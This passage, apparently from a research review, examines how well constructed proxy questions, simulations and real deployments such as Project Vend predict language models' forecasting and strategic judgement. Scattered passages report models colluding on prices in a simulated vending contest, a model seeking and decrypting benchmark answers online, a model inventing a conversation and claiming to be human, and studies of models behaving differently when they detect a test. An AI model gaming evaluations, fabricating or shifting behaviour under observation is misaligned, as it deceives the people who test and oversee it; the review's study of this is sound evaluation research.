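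Models and people read the same 500-word summaries, which left out names and the amount raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and chose the one it expected to raise more money. The researchers ranked the projects by how often each one won across these 870 comparisons. They also recruited 346 managers, who each judged three pairs, and combined their answers into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera, so that they couldn't use AI.

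| Forecaster | Correlation with final ranking | Pairs in correct order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favourite projects raised, as a share of the total for the five that raised the most. Five projects chosen at random would average about 19%. The managers did badly at ordering the whole list but well at finding the few big successes, which is what an investor with limited money mainly needs. The opposite was true of the best investor. As with scoring rules for probabilities, the choice of measure can decide who looks like the better judge.

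The contest was not quite equal. Each of the 346 managers judged three comparisons, which gave only slightly more than one judgement per comparison overall, so their ranking combines many people's brief impressions. GPT-5 wrote the summaries and may have presented the projects in a way that suited language models. The sample of 30 projects was also small, and the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual standard for significance.

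Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects, this time with models only. The models' rankings in the two tests had a correlation of 0.54, so differences between models partly carried over. General ability may account for part of this. Across the 19 models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, explained about a third of the variation in forecasting performance in the original test.

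Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the best forecasters of real projects but did worse than the average student at running the company in the battery simulation. Anyone who had chosen a forecaster by its simulation score would probably have rejected both.

The simulation may still have measured something useful. Forecasting which of two projects will raise more money is a different task from running a company for eight years, where early mistakes limit later choices. Kickstarter also tests only part of strategic judgement, because the outcome arrives within weeks, no competitor responds to the forecast, and raising money is only the beginning of building a business. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and, despite their objection to simulations, suggest building more realistic ones in which models could practise before facing real markets.

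### A simulated vending machine

Running a small shop requires many easy decisions that have to fit together. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model operates a simulated vending machine. The model has to order stock, set prices and keep enough money to continue. In the original tests, performance often deteriorated over long periods.

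The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest or difficult suppliers, late and failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, and the best models earn only a small fraction of that. But the estimate comes from a calculation, and people who actually played might earn much less.

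Andon Labs has also made models compete against each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest this summer in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a machine on the same busy street and could exchange emails. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure isn't comparable to Andon Labs' estimate because competition lowers what any one machine can earn.

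The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price-fixing between competitors would usually be illegal in a real market, but a score that counts only money rewards it if it works. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending benchmark, makes the related point that final results reveal little about why a model succeeded or failed, so someone has to read the record of what it did.

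### Claude's shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

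The shop lost money. Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it turned down easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to remember the request. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Customers also talked it into giving discounts and free products. One customer questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all customers were staff. Claude then announced it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days.

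In late March, Claude invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. It later claimed to be a person who would wear a blue blazer and deliver products in person. The episode lasted until the next day, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

*Vending-Bench* had already shown that models could become unreliable over long periods, even when each task was easy. But the shop's customers created a different problem. They could bargain, joke and deliberately mislead Claude, and its eagerness to please them cost the shop money. Andon Labs used its experience with real shops to make the second version of the simulation harder.

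A second phase went better. Anthropic reports in its December update to *Project Vend* (2025) that it replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claude also had better tools, including a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes.

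Anthropic also gave Claude a manager, another AI agent that set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for generous treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found groups of identical models agreeing on wrong answers.

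Some of the remaining failures would be hard to simulate because nobody would think of them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire them as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about how people had voted on a name for the manager, and announced that a staff member was now the chief executive.

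Project Vend can't show how well simulated success predicts real success. It tested only one business, even though that business had branches in three cities. The model, tools and instructions all changed between phases, and the customers grew tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement has several possible explanations. The customers were also unusual, since many worked on AI and enjoyed trying to trick it. Anthropic says that simulations such as *Vending-Bench* "only get you so far".

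A better test would have several models run both simulated and real shops with the same tools, then compare their rankings. Andon Labs may be well placed to do this. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company had installed seven real machines, each run by one or more AI agents, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The models would have to take turns at each location, because a weaker model in a busy office could look better than a stronger one in a quiet office.

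## How the constructions compare, and how each can mislead

The table orders the eight constructions roughly by how much the builder decides, from those where real data determine the answer to those where the builder chooses everything.

| Construction | Hidden answer | Where it comes from | What the answerer sees | What earns the score | Outside check of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished statistics | Average for an unusual group | Records of real people, companies and jobs | Description of the group | A distribution, compared with five records | None |
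| Fermi problems | Rough quantity | Facts and a formula | The question, sometimes with facts | Closeness to the answer, or a range that contains it | Only between sets of Fermi problems |
| ForecastBench-Sim | Later state of a strategy game | Continuing the game | A report on the game at turn 60 | Probabilities and quantiles | Correlation of 0.43 with real forecasting |
| Simulated businesses | Effects of the player's decisions | The game's equations | Results after each round | Profit, revenue or final value | Graduates' careers and one real business |
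| Ground Truth | Causes and future of a society | The program and further runs | Data, surveys and experiments on request | Causal diagram, predictions and recommended actions | None |
| FOCUS | What would have happened otherwise | Reruns with one change | A simulated history | Counterfactual forecasts | None published |
| Simulated epidemics | Later infections | Equations with random settings | 60 days of unlabelled numbers | Quantiles | Similar pattern in real outbreaks and prices |
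| Written case files | A probability or a culprit | A model the builder chose | A story containing the evidence | Answers, sometimes with reasons | None |

The more the builder controls the truth, the more her assumptions determine what counts as good judgement. When she uses unpublished statistics, she chooses the group but not its average. When she writes a case file, she chooses every probability, and a reader who sensibly disagrees with one loses marks. Caution looked wise in the simulated epidemics because they always ended, and foolish in the battery game because the new technology always paid off.

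Builders sometimes have to decide what a word means. For *CivWorldBench*, Li and colleagues changed Freeciv's code so that more aggressive civilisations respond differently to ceasefires and persist longer in wars. This gave questions about aggression definite answers, but someone who takes aggression to mean starting wars might rank the same civilisations differently.

A builder can check for this problem by changing a debatable assumption and seeing whether the ranking of the answerers changes. If it does, she can ask people with different views to build their own versions and rely only on the results that all the versions share.

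The outside checks are mostly weak. Overall scores on *CivWorldBench* correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with four leaderboards for real forecasting, but each comparison covered only four to six models. Li and colleagues also found that, for the same models, a general-capability index matched the real forecasting results more closely than their own scores did on three of the four leaderboards. The comparison on the fourth included only three models. Someone choosing a forecaster might therefore have learned as much from the index as from the benchmark.

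### Leaked answers and familiar rules

A sign of contamination is that a model does much better on questions published before its training than on new ones of the same type. The usual remedy is to use the same program to generate new questions for each test.

A new question set can still include questions with familiar answers. Renda and colleagues note that overall figures, such as the share of Americans with diabetes, are widely reported. Comparing a model's errors on their 19 whole-dataset averages with its errors on unusual groups would help show how much it relies on published figures.

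Fresh generation also doesn't hide how a well-known game works. Freeciv's code and players' advice are online, so a model might already know that becoming a republic tends to increase trade, without inferring it from the evidence. An adviser wouldn't have this advantage in an unfamiliar political crisis.

Li and colleagues tested models on 250 additional worlds with different settings, 128 of which used another set of rules. Gemma 4 31B's numerical forecasts became less accurate relative to a simple trend, while Claude Opus 5's changed little. But both sets of rules come with Freeciv, so models could have read about either. A stricter test would use invented rules, such as one that makes republics reduce trade, and check whether models notice the difference from the world's history.

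A model with internet access may also look for the answers during the test. According to a forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find and decrypt the benchmark's answers online when tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, instead of solving the problems. Builders therefore need to keep the answer key out of reach as well as out of the training data.

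### Good scores without good judgement

An answerer can often do well by following a simple rule. To detect this, the builder can score the rule as if it were another answerer. Li and colleagues use a trend that extends the change between the two most recent reports. If a civilisation had 10 cities forty turns ago and has 14 now, the trend predicts 20 cities in another sixty turns. Their score for numerical forecasts is based on

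1 − (model's error ÷ trend's error).

If the trend's average error is 5 cities and the model's is 3.15, the model scores 0.37. A score of 0 would mean the model did no better than the trend. The best model, GLM-5.3, also averaged 0.37 in the main setting. For questions about which civilisation will lead, the simple rule is that the current leader stays ahead.

A model that makes good numerical forecasts may not understand the players. GLM-5.3 did no better than chance at ranking civilisations by traits such as aggression. A benchmark with only numerical forecasts would not have shown this.

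Another check is to withhold evidence, as with the clues in a case file. When Li and colleagues removed the earlier history from some of their prompts, the model they tested, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, made worse forecasts. This suggests that it was using the history.

A model can also predict the final outcome well but the steps leading to it badly. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked models to predict the intermediate steps as well as the outcome. Depending on the model and method, between 4.7% and 9.5% of predictions beat the simple rule on the final answer but not on the intermediate steps. The builder of a simulation can score those steps too, because the program records them.

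### How many questions a comparison needs

The questions are too easy to separate strong models if they all score close to the maximum, and too noisy if even an answerer with extra information does little better than chance. Li and colleagues gave a statistical model detailed records of the civilisations' behaviour over 80 turns, including information the language models didn't have. It ranked only 59% of pairs correctly on their traits, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy was 66% on pairs with large differences, so leaving out near-ties would make the questions more informative.

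The number of questions needed depends on how much the difference between two models varies from one question to the next. Suppose two models answer the same questions in a pilot, and the builder subtracts one model's Brier score from the other's on each question. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, and she wants to detect an average difference of 0.02. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, she needs about

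(2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 784

independent questions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many questions.

Questions about the same simulated world aren't independent. If the differences within a world have a correlation of 0.05, the formula for repeated answers gives these results:

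| Questions per world | Independent questions each world is worth | Worlds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 784 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 77 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 47 |
| No limit | 20 | 40 |

With fewer than 40 worlds, no number of extra questions would be enough. Lee and colleagues used 11 worlds, which may be enough to separate very different models but probably not similar ones.

A builder can also check her calculation by scoring a model on part of the test. Kimi K3's overall score on *CivWorldBench* was 21.9 out of 100 on all 1,900 decision points and 25.1 on a sample of 60. That 3.2-point difference is larger than the 2.7-point gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on the full set, so 60 decision points would be too few to rank those two models reliably.

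### Models that recognise a test

A reader who knows that a case file is an exercise can use that knowledge to solve it. In the case with two witnesses, the reader might reason that the author would mention the clerk's phone call to the driver only if she was repeating his account. This reasoning doesn't work with a real file, which may contain hundreds of irrelevant calls.

Language models can often tell tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presented 12 models with records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. It measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.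 In one of the study's prompts, the model has to consider whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer would look like, as the builder of a proxy question always does.

Much of models' ability to tell tests from real requests may come from recognising the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 downloadable models, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. On prompts where a test could look like casual conversation and a real request could look like a benchmark question, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well before were close to guessing.

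Models are less likely to mention a test when nobody asks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are minimums. Extended reasoning seems to increase awareness of tests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), three models were 9 to 31 percentage points more likely to show awareness of a test with extended reasoning than without it. With reasoning, they noticed signs such as an "unusually structured specification", which many constructed questions also have.

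Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly.

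The size and cause of the effect are less clear. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess their response reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. The models may therefore have been reacting to any hint that their answer mattered. Models that were better at detecting tests didn't consistently change their behaviour more.

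These experiments measured refusals and misbehaviour, not the quality of estimates or forecasts. A model that recognises a Fermi problem might try harder than usual, or it might give the textbook answer instead of its own best guess. To find out, a builder could ask for the same quantity in a quiz and in an ordinary work request, as Ahmed (2025) recommends for tests more generally. She would also need a version that changes the wording but keeps the framing, because a difference between the quiz and the work request might come from the wording alone. Nayan and colleagues found that even neutral rewording made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate on a related task.

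A model may suspect a test even when the question looks realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the test environment from suspicion caused by the task. The institute took real tasks from its staff's use of an AI coding tool and ran them in its test environment. If a model is more suspicious of these tasks there than in normal use, something about the environment is revealing the test, and the builder can try to fix it. But a model may suspect any request to make a high-stakes decision, because it rarely gets such requests in real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that whether models recognised a test depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

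When builders can't stop a model from recognising a test, they can still check whether recognition affects the result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* removed the answers that mentioned a test and found that its main comparison hardly changed. This check misses recognition that the answers don't mention, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing how detectable a test is alongside its results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

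### An order of work for new proxy questions

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know which language model to consult about whether ceasefires will last. It could build and use a set of proxy questions in this order:

1. Write down the target question and the decision that depends on it. The ministry might ask whether a ceasefire will hold for a year because it has to decide whether to send monitors.
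2. List the abilities that a good answer requires, and choose a construction that tests them. Judging what each side wants is probably essential here, so a simulated conflict would be more useful than a Fermi problem.
3. Record the assumptions that determine the answers. Someone with a different view of why ceasefires fail should then build a second version.
4. Choose the scoring rule and the simple rules that models have to beat, such as always giving the usual share of simulated ceasefires that last.
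5. Run a pilot. Some models should answer without the evidence, and some should get the questions as ordinary work requests. People should also solve a sample to find errors and missing information.
6. Calculate from the pilot how many simulated conflicts the comparison needs, and generate them with new random seeds.
7. Before scoring the models, reserve real cases for an outside check. The ministry could collect the models' forecasts for ceasefires signed over the next few months. There may be only a few, so it could add questions with quicker answers, such as whether fighting will resume within 30 days. Nobody should use these cases to revise the proxy questions. Once the outcomes are known, the ministry can check whether the proxy scores predicted the models' accuracy better than a general-capability index did.

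## Whether results on constructed questions carry over to strategy and safety

Researchers have worked least on the last step in the ministry's plan, a check against real ceasefires. Most existing checks compare how a few models rank on a constructed test and on a real one. Studies of human forecasters and of training are better evidence of whether the two tests require the same skills.

### Agreement between rankings

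Even a high correlation is weak evidence if it comes from only a few models. Suppose five models' scores on a proxy and on real questions have a correlation of 0.8. To find which true correlations are compatible with an observed value r, statisticians often use Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). Its standard error is about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Here

z = ½ ln(1.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.10, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71.

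The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.29 to 2.48. Converted back into correlations, this is −0.28 to 0.99, so the proxy could rank models almost perfectly or slightly worse than chance. With 16 models, the same correlation of 0.8 would have a lower limit of about 0.5.

Li and colleagues pooled *CivWorldBench*'s small comparisons with real forecasting leaderboards and found a correlation of 0.73 between game scores and forecasting scores across ten models. Randomly reassigning the game scores among the models produced a correlation this strong less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the correlation could still arise because models with greater general capability do better at both tasks.

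The figures for *ForecastBench-Sim* allow a rough estimate of how much general capability explains. Scores in the game had a correlation of 0.43 with real forecasting and 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between real forecasting and the index. If general capability were the only link between the game and real forecasting, their correlation would be about 0.48 × 0.68 = 0.33, which is most of the observed 0.43. The correlation left among models of equal capability is

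(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) ÷ √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.104 ÷ 0.643 ≈ 0.16.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, someone choosing between two equally capable models by their game scores would pick the better real forecaster about 55% of the time.

This calculation is illustrative, because the three correlations come from different sets of 30, 31 and 23 models. Even if they came from the same 23 models, the interval around 0.16 would run from about −0.28 to 0.55. Luck in the 11 games probably makes the estimate too low, while any general ability the index misses makes it too high. For forecasts 30 turns ahead, where both of the game's correlations are 0.63, the same calculation gives 0.35. Short-range game forecasts may therefore measure something useful beyond general capability, but the interval around 0.35 also includes zero.

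### When a small change in the task alters the ranking

Models that forecast well don't necessarily give good advice, even about the same game. Li and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, play as a civilisation and revise its plans with advice from four models, including itself. They tried each plan four times for 20 turns and compared its results with those of a plan the player had revised alone. The middle columns show how much of the distance between the floor and the estimated ceiling each adviser covered on two parts of the benchmark.

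| Adviser | Forecasting | Inferring hidden traits and rules | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | +0.19 |

The model that forecast most accurately gave the worst advice. In one game, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the player had mistaken a conditional risk of losing a city for a certainty. It advised spending the remaining gold on a single well-placed defender, which saved two cities. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and this slowed the civilisation's research.

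Li and colleagues conclude that useful advice depends more on reading opponents and predicting the effects of actions than on extending trends. The order of the advisers in the third column matches their order in the last, but with four advisers this would happen by chance one time in 24. Ranking them by their overall scores for predicting the effects of interventions gives a different order from the last column. In games played over 150 turns, the estimated benefit of advice was too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

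Real questions show a similar problem. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested models on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. Their benchmark, BTF-2, includes about 10,000 saved web pages for each question. An *agent*, a model that can search and read for itself, searches only these pages, so it can't look up what happened later. The researchers, from the company FutureSearch, also gave the models ready-made research summaries and no search tools. The table shows the Brier scores:

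| Model | Finds its own evidence | Receives summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the change in ranking is still informative. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when the models did their own research, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first when they were given the summaries. Most constructed questions supply the evidence, as the summaries do, so someone who used such questions to choose a research assistant might have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Claude Opus 4.6 was better at the whole job.

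### Short tests that predict people's forecasts

The evidence of transfer is better in people. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a team led by Mark Himmelstein describes a one-hour test it developed to identify good forecasters. Scores on the test explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. But the test includes some real forecasting questions, so this figure doesn't show how well constructed questions work alone.

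A summary of an earlier version, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that the whole test explained more than 60% of the variation and that the tasks with known answers explained about 40% by themselves. The 40% figure is equivalent to a correlation of √0.40 ≈ 0.63, so someone choosing between two people by their scores on these tasks would pick the better forecaster about 72% of the time.

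The tasks are simpler than most of the constructed questions in this field. One checks for *denominator neglect*, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger. Another tests whether people revise probabilities correctly. A typical puzzle of this type has two bags of chips, one 60% red and the other 40% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws three chips, putting each back before drawing the next. If all three are red, the odds that the chips came from the redder bag are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)³ = 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

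*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pilot study compared such tasks with real forecasts. The 170 participants, recruited through Facebook, took the tasks in two weekly surveys and made forecasts in another, each answering 15 questions on subjects such as economics, politics and entertainment. The researchers scored their quantile forecasts with a strictly proper rule. They then used data from a second study of more than 1,000 people to check that the tasks they had selected predicted forecasting accuracy in a new group.

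General intelligence probably explains part of this. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. But the newer test's measures of Bayesian reasoning and of sensitivity to base rates (how common something is) predicted accuracy even after accounting for intelligence. The calculation for *ForecastBench-Sim* showed only a weak result of this type in models.

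The tests are less useful at the top of the range. The earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. With the newer version, a third of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored below the 75th percentile, so an organisation that hired only from the top quarter of scorers would have rejected them.

Merkle and colleagues address part of this problem by choosing each person's next task based on their results so far. Another easy task reveals little about someone who has done well, so the procedure picks one that separates good forecasters from very good ones. A builder comparing strong language models could do the same. Otherwise the models might all get nearly everything right, and the remaining differences would depend on a few ambiguous questions.

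A test that predicts how accurately people forecast may not do the same for language models. Someone who avoids denominator neglect probably thinks carefully about proportions in other situations too, but a model may avoid it because textbooks describe this exact mistake. Before anyone could use the test to choose between models, its scores would have to predict the accuracy of real forecasts across many models.

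### Training on constructed questions

A training experiment can provide stronger evidence than a correlation. Researchers can take two copies of a model, train one on constructed questions, and test both on real ones. Because the copies start with the same ability, starting ability can't explain any difference in their results. A third copy, trained on the same number of unrelated problems, would show whether the subject of the questions mattered or any extra practice would have helped.

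In the closest large study on forecasting, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on forecasting questions generated automatically from news reports. They then tested the models on events between May and August 2025, without access to later news. Training improved accuracy, calibration and consistency, and a model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial ones. Calibration also improved on other popular benchmarks, which suggests that models can learn some general habits of expressing uncertainty. But real events determined the answers, so the study doesn't show that models can learn the same habits from an invented world.

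Studies of statistical forecasting come closer to this. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) describes models that learn from large collections of time series, such as sales records. Adding artificial series to the training data reduced one model's error by 7%, from 0.116 to 0.108 on a scaled version of CRPS. Other model designs improved by similar amounts.

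*TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) studies forecasting models that read text alongside the numbers. Few real series come with useful text, so the researchers generated some for training. The resulting models also worked on real datasets, and the paper proves a limit on how much accuracy this substitution can cost:

error on real text ≤ lowest achievable error + 2L(εᵣ + εₛ).

L is the most the forecasting error can change when the model's numerical representation of the text changes by one unit. εᵣ and εₛ are the distances of the real and synthetic text from the meaning both are supposed to express. Replacing one type of text with the other can change a model's error by at most L(εᵣ + εₛ). The factor of 2 arises because the proof makes this replacement twice, once for the model trained on synthetic text and once for the best possible model it is compared with. If L is 0.5 and both distances are 0.05,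 the loss can be at most 0.1.

The same reasoning helps explain why transfer to strategy is uncertain. A synthetic description and a real description of a sales series can refer to the same sales, but a report on a game civilisation and a report on a real country don't have a shared meaning in this sense, so nobody can measure how far apart they are. Transfer can fail even between similar tasks. For example, training on synthetic Fermi problems barely helped T5 with real ones. None of these studies trained a model on an invented society and tested it on real strategic decisions.

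If a developer trains a model on proxy questions, the model's later scores on them become weaker evidence, because it may have learned how the builder's program generates answers. An evaluator would then need proxy questions that are built differently.

### How far to rely on an answer

Someone who asks for advice needs to know how often it will be wrong, and this depends heavily on the questions. On BTF-2, the best single agent had a Brier score of 0.131. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the best AI system scored about 0.059 on *ForecastBench*'s prediction-market questions in April 2026, and superforecasters scored 0.039. The events on *ForecastBench* may have been easier to predict, so these figures don't show that its best system was twice as good as the one on BTF-2. Some systems also received the market's forecasts. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did, its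 answers had a 0.994 correlation with the market's, so its score was mostly evidence about the market.

Comparing scores with those of a simple forecast removes some of the effect of question difficulty. The published components of the BTF-2 scores imply that always forecasting the overall share of events that happened would have scored about 0.20. The best agent improved on this by about 0.07. In *CivWorldBench*, the largest improvement over the usual frequencies was 0.025. That baseline was harder to beat because it used a separate frequency for each type of event, and the models couldn't search for more information. A government couldn't use either figure to determine how much to trust a forecast about a treaty.

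Calibration can also change when the questions stay the same. Liptay and colleagues report roughly the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was 0.005 when the model did its own research and 0.015 when it used the supplied summaries. Taking square roots, the typical gap rose from about 7 to 12 percentage points. A correction fitted to the model's probabilities in one setting would have been wrong in the other.

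If a system answers 300 independent proxy questions without a serious error, its true error rate on questions of that type from the same source is probably below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. Its error rate could still be much higher on a decision that differs from all 300 in some important way.

### Mistakes about leaders' incentives

Proxies are more useful for finding faults. For example, the errors that more capable models made on simulated epidemics led researchers to find similar errors on real data. Researchers can also start with a fault in real forecasts and then build questions to study it.

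Liptay and colleagues looked for such faults in the forecasts of their best single agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6. They selected 130 questions, about half because the agent's forecasts were very inaccurate and half because they were much worse than those of a more elaborate forecasting system. The second group matters because a poor score can be bad luck, but a better forecast from information available at the time suggests the agent could have done better.

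Expert forecasters found significant errors in the agent's strategic reasoning in 24 of the 130 cases. Some errors were in the forecasting itself. For example, the agent might argue that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then give too low a probability to a milder one. It also relied too heavily on past frequencies when something had disrupted the process behind them. In its reasoning about the world, the agent mainly misunderstood what political and business leaders wanted, or misjudged whether they would do what they said.

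One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new strike, lasting at least a week, before the end of 2025. Their union was already holding a two-week warning strike, and its president had said at a press conference that the next one would be total. The agent gave a 72% chance of a new strike. But the president had also said at the press conference that the union would meet again before deciding, and negotiators had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The more elaborate system gave a 30% chance, and the lecturers reached an agreement with the government without another strike.

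A simple calculation shows why a threat can be weak evidence. Suppose 30% of unions in this position intend to strike, and all of them threaten to. Suppose 80% of the others also make the threat, because it helps them negotiate. After hearing it, the probability that a union intends to strike is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35.

The threat should raise the estimate by only five percentage points. If just 20% of the other unions bluffed, the estimate should be 68%. A case file could test whether a model accounts for this difference, but a real forecaster also has to judge how common bluffing is.

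In the other published case, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste-reduction bill without holding it. The agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It had not considered that Brazil would host the UN climate summit COP30 in November, which gave the government a reason to pass the bill beforehand. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit. In a repeat run, the agent found information about the summit but still gave only 35%, so the error wasn't just a failure to search.

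These results don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Liptay and colleagues chose the 130 questions because the forecasts were poor, and they acknowledge that their benchmark's focus on politics and policy may have made errors about incentives more common. They also didn't check accurate forecasts for bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer. Still, both cases depended on motives that the standard computer players in a strategy game don't have. A model could do well on questions about those players' cities and treasuries and still be unable to judge whether a union leader was bluffing.

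### What a strategist has to do besides forecast

In both of these cases, someone had already decided what to ask. Good Judgment argues that no benchmark measures the work of choosing questions, and that language models are still poor at it. In its trials, models assumed that nonexistent data was available and missed the political context that would make a question useful. The company sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Models can help to write large numbers of answerable questions, as Chandak and colleagues' automated process shows, but a question can be clear and still have little to do with the decision. The Ground Truth researchers had a related problem when they didn't think to ask about eating.

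The people involved also adapt to one another's strategies. In the strike example, a government might learn from the forecaster that most threats are bluffs and stop making concessions. Unions would then gain less from bluffing, so fewer would do it, and a larger share of the remaining threats would be real. If the forecaster kept using the old rate of bluffing, she would become less accurate because the government had acted on her advice. The rule-based players in *ForecastBench-Sim* don't adapt in this way.

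Some questions have no useful precedent. A forecaster asked about a strike can look at earlier strikes, but someone asked about the first AI system able to do a new kind of harm has to choose among loose comparisons. A simulation can present a situation that the answerer has never seen. But its builder needs to know the rules that determine what happens, and in a truly unprecedented situation people disagree about those rules.

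Strategists also have to decide what is worth achieving. The builder of a proxy question must decide this before the question can have a correct answer. In the battery game, the score's designers did so when they chose its weights.

### Whether to delay releasing a model

Suppose an AI developer has a new model that is ready for customers but might have a dangerous fault. The company can release it now or spend three more months testing it. Before asking an AI adviser what to do, its managers could divide the decision into smaller judgements and look for a proxy for each:

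| Judgement | Possible proxy | What the proxy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will try to misuse the model? | Fermi problems about rare behaviour | Attempts that nobody has recorded |
| Will two safeguards fail together? | Case files with shared causes of failure | Attackers who look for a shared weakness |
| Would more testing find a fault? | Simulated products with hidden faults | Faults unlike any the testers expect |
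| How will competitors respond to a delay? | A simulated market with competing firms | What the real managers want and believe |
| How bad would an unprecedented harm be? | None | The whole judgement |
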